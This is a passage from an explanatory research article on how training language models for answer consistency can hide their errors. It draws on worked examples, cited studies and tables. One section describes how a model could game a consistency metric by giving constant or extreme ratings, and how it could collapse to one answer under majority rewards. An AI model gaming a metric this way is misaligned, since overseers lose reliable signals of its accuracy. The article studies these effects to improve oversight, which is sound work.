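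The majority answer is therefore wrong on 260 questions. The model gives the same wrong answer to every variant of 60 of these questions, and its answers differ across variants of the other 200. A tester who treats any changed answer as a warning catches those 200 errors. The developer then trains the model until it gives the original majority answer to every variant.

| | Before training | After training |
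|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a single prompt | 70.8% | 74% |
| Wrong majority answers | 260 | 260 |
| Wrong majority answers that flips reveal | 200 | 0 |
| Questions with unanimous answers | 600 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy of unanimous answers | 90% | 74% |
| AUROC, with any flip as the warning | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The training helps someone who asks each question only once, since 32 more answers are right. But a majority vote over the untrained model's answers would also have been right 74 percent of the time, and the changes in its answers would still have been visible, so the training only removes the need to ask several times.

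Before training, a person who reviewed the 400 split questions would find 200 errors. After training, nothing distinguishes those questions from the rest, so the reviewer would have to pick 400 at random and would find about 104 errors.

Agreement also becomes a worse estimate of accuracy. Its calibration error rises from 0.14 to 0.26 if, on average, 70 percent of a split question's variants produce the majority answer.

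The example assumes that training copies the original majority answers and changes nothing else. In real training, the majority answers can change. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked them while Llama-3.2-3B trained on competition problems, and found that the share of problems whose majority answer changed from one training step to the next rose sharply early on. Some of these changes correct errors, as Wilson and colleagues found, and others introduce them, so the number of errors could end up above or below 260.

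### Agreement before and after training

Training can raise agreement much faster than accuracy. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 in two ways, rewarding it for matching either its own majority answer or the correct one. Agreement among repeated samples rose much faster when the reward was for matching the majority answer. It soon neared its maximum, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125.

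Accuracy rose from 7.5 percent to 22.1 percent after training with majority answers and to 62.7 percent after training with correct ones. The last figure is inflated because Yang and colleagues tested the model on the same 30 problems whose answers they had used in training. The gap between the two kinds of training was also much smaller for Qwen3-8B, which reached 33.0 percent with majority answers and 34.1 percent with correct ones.

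Yang and colleagues also tried giving less weight to questions on which the model produced few distinct answers. With their full method, which includes this penalty, agreement rose more slowly and settled at a lower level. But the penalty itself raised average accuracy by less than one point in each of five models. Limiting the rise in agreement is therefore not enough to make answers much more accurate.

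These results don't measure how well agreement still separates right answers from wrong ones. The closest measurement comes from questions about charts. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) drew each set of data in eight styles, varying features such as the colours and the plotting software. All eight charts showed the same data, so they had the same right answer. Before training, agreement across the eight charts had an AUROC of 0.864 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images.

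They then trained this model on its own majority answers for five types of chart and tested it on those types and two held-out ones, pie charts and charts with logarithmic axes. The table shows the range of changes over five runs.

| | Trained chart types | Held-out chart types |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority answer | Fell by 3.6 to 21.2 points | Fell by 10.4 to 27.2 points |
| AUROC of agreement | Fell by 0.014 to 0.124 | Rose by 0.009 to 0.100 |

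On the trained types, agreement predicted errors less well after training in every run, though the decline was far smaller than in the invented example. The training was brief, with three passes over 250 questions, and probably left many answers inconsistent across versions of the same question.

The rise on held-out types is harder to explain. Khanbayov and Kurban say the model became more self-consistent on charts it now read less accurately, but that alone would not raise the AUROC. Perhaps the answers that stayed right were mostly on the easiest charts, where agreement is highest. Each run had only 100 held-out questions, so the smaller changes may also be due to chance.

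Khanbayov and Kurban explain the link between agreement and accuracy by how widely a model's wrong answers are spread. Let p be the probability of the right answer and β the probability of the most common wrong one. They call the errors diffuse at level L if

β ≤ (1 − p)/L.

A wrong answer then has a probability of at most 1/L. If L is 2, an answer that the model gives more than half the time, over many variants, must be right. Training on a wrong majority answer concentrates the wrong replies on one answer and pushes L towards 1, where even a unanimous answer is not guaranteed to be right. Before training, L was already 1 for 27 to 31 percent of the questions with a wrong majority, depending on the model, so those questions had no guarantee even then.

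Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for reworded text. The nearest results measure a model's confidence instead of the agreement among its answers. In *Test-Time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested models that the earlier *Co-rewarding* study had trained on about 14,000 mathematics problems. One was trained on ordinary majority answers and another with the Co-rewarding method, which also uses rephrased questions. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in a reply. These are the results for Qwen3-8B-Base.

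| Training | Test | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | MATH-500 | 60.6% | 0.911 | 0.305 |
| Majority answers | MATH-500 | 78.2% | 0.962 | 0.180 |
| Co-rewarding | MATH-500 | 81.0% | 0.967 | 0.157 |
| None | AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 0.912 | 0.778 |
| Majority answers | AIME 2025 | 7.5% | 0.937 | 0.862 |
| Co-rewarding | AIME 2025 | 11.3% | 0.946 | 0.834 |

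Confidence rose on both tests under both methods. Calibration error fell on MATH-500 because accuracy rose more, but it grew on AIME 2025, where accuracy fell.

Training that does not aim at consistency may also make changed answers a weaker sign of error. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 in models trained only to predict text and 0.51 in versions trained to follow instructions. They focused their repeated sampling on wrong answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 95 percent, which may explain why the AUROC of 0.51 is so low. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, measured 0.66 to 0.78 for three models trained to follow instructions.

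Li and colleagues also tried the reverse of consistency training, teaching models to phrase each known right answer in many ways. They hoped that wrong answers would then vary in meaning as well as wording. For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, this training raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.778 to 0.807, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.775. For Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the AUROC from 0.732 to 0.805, but ordinary fine-tuning raised it almost as much, to 0.803.

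### Can consistency be both the target and the measure?

A consistency score may predict accuracy less well after consistency training. In a model without such training, agreement across variants usually reflects a large margin, which tends to go with a right answer. After training, the variants may agree only because the model was trained to be consistent. A question that once split them 55 to 45 can then look the same as one on which they always agreed.

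Caspar Oesterheld studied whether consistency could serve as a reward in fields such as philosophy, where reliable answer keys are scarce. In an experiment that a colleague shared on the forum LessWrong, language models rated written critiques, including 398 reworded versions. For each pair of versions, the measure of inconsistency is

D = (x̄ − ȳ)² − (s₁² + s₂²)/n,

where x̄ and ȳ are the average ratings of the two versions, s₁² and s₂² are the variances of those ratings, and n is the number of ratings per version. The second term removes the difference that random sampling would produce by itself.

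A model could score perfectly on D by giving every critique the same rating. Oesterheld therefore divides the average of D by the variance of the model's ratings across the whole dataset. A model can still exploit this measure by giving mostly extreme ratings, which increases the variance.

Oesterheld tried 116 combinations of prompt and sampling temperature with GPT-5 Nano and compared inconsistency with the model's error in ranking the critiques. The correlation was 0.24, so differences in consistency accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in error. For Claude Haiku 3 the correlation was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Across 32 models it was 0.38, or 0.19 with one outlier included. Noise in both measures probably lowers these correlations.

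The experiment selected among existing prompts and did not train a model. Training optimizes the score much harder and can lead to shortcuts that an ordinary prompt would rarely produce, such as a model collapsing to one constant answer when it is rewarded for matching the majority. The weak correlation for GPT-5 Nano therefore gives little reason to expect that training for consistency would improve accuracy.

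### Checks for a trained model

A developer can keep one kind of variant out of training and use it only for testing. After training on paraphrases, for example, the developer could reorder the options or change the layout and count how often the answer changes. This would still miss errors that have spread to every form of the question. The chart experiment does not show how well this works, because it held out types of chart rather than styles of drawing.

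The held-out variants also have to be ones that affect the model's answers. In the chart experiment, the choice of plotting software changed answers more than twice as much as any other feature, and most features had no clear effect. Because of a software fault, Khanbayov and Kurban at one stage drew every chart with the same plotting software. Agreement then seemed to predict errors less well than token probability in all three models. After they fixed the fault, agreement was better in two models and about equal in the third.

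If the developer keeps a copy of the original model, its flips can still signal errors. In the invented example, running the same questions through the original model would again flag 200 of the 260 errors, along with 200 right answers, and miss the 60 stable errors. False alarms would become more common if the trained model had learned to answer questions on which the original was unsure. Comparing the two models' answers would show where training had changed the majority answer, but not whether the new answer was better.

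Zhang and colleagues propose a training method that indirectly supports this check. The method rewards a model for matching its majority answer and teaches it to state a confidence equal to the share of samples that gave the same answer. Those shares come from a stored record that starts with the original model's answers. After each pass through the questions, the method updates the record by combining 99 percent of its old value with 1 percent from the new answers. After ten passes, the original answers would still make up about 90 percent of the record.

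On AIME 2024, this method raised the AUROC of Qwen3-4B's stated confidence from 0.652 to 0.856. The AUROC was only 0.574 when confidence was trained on whether the answer matched the majority. Without the stored record, confidence rose towards 1 on wrong answers in four example questions. The method concerns stated confidence and repeated samples of one prompt, but the results suggest that the original model's disagreement stays informative after training.

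Measuring the remaining errors requires checking some answers, which a developer can do by hand on a random sample of the unanimous ones. In the invented example, a sample of 100 would contain about 10 errors before training and 26 after. Finding 26 errors would put the true error rate between roughly 17 and 35 percent.

This check is needed even when agreement is high. In Ding's data, about half of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers on GPQA Diamond were wrong even without consistency training. But checking a random sample doesn't identify which of the unchecked answers are wrong, and it can miss rare faults. If all 100 checked answers were right, the true error rate could still be about 3 percent.

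The developer can learn more by dividing the sample according to whether the original model's answers to each question were unanimous or split. In the example, the error rate would be near 10 percent for 50 answers from the unanimous group and near 50 percent for 50 from the split group. A gap that large would show that the original model's changed answers were still useful for locating errors.

For tasks that sort items into classes, Errica and colleagues offer a pair of measures. Let p(c|x) be the average probability, over rewordings of the prompt, that the model puts item x in class c. Sensitivity is

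S(x) = −Σ p(c|x) log p(c|x) / log C,

where C is the number of classes. It ranges from 0, when the model always chooses the same class, to 1, when it is equally likely to choose any of them. Computing it requires no answer key. Their class-based consistency compares two items, x and x′, that belong to the same true class:

K(x, x′) = 1 − ½ Σ |p(c|x) − p(c|x′)|.

Suppose two questions ask for dates and both belong in the class "number". After training, a model puts the first in "number" and the second in "description" under every wording. Sensitivity is 0 for both questions, so it doesn't reveal the error, but consistency is also 0, which does. If the model instead puts both in "description" under every wording, sensitivity is still 0 and consistency is 1, so neither measure reveals the errors. A model that puts every item in one class also gets a sensitivity of 0 and a consistency of 1.

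Class-based consistency adds little once training has made every answer stable. When sensitivity is 0, average consistency within a class is the sum of the squared shares of its items that the model puts in each class. If the model puts 74 percent in the right class and 26 percent in one wrong class, consistency is 0.74² + 0.26², or about 0.62. Consistency is the same if the shares are reversed and most of the answers are wrong, so a developer who knows the true classes would learn more by calculating accuracy. The measure is still useful if the developer knows that certain items belong to the same class but not which class it is.

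Developers can also use sensitivity to find and fix the cause of a disagreement instead of training the model to answer consistently. When Llama 3 70B sorted questions by type, the ten questions on which it was most sensitive all asked for dates. Errica and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt explaining that questions about dates belong in the class "number". Across 30 rewordings of the prompt, accuracy on those ten questions rose from 51 to 86 percent. Sensitivity also fell, because the new sentence supplied a rule missing from the original prompt.
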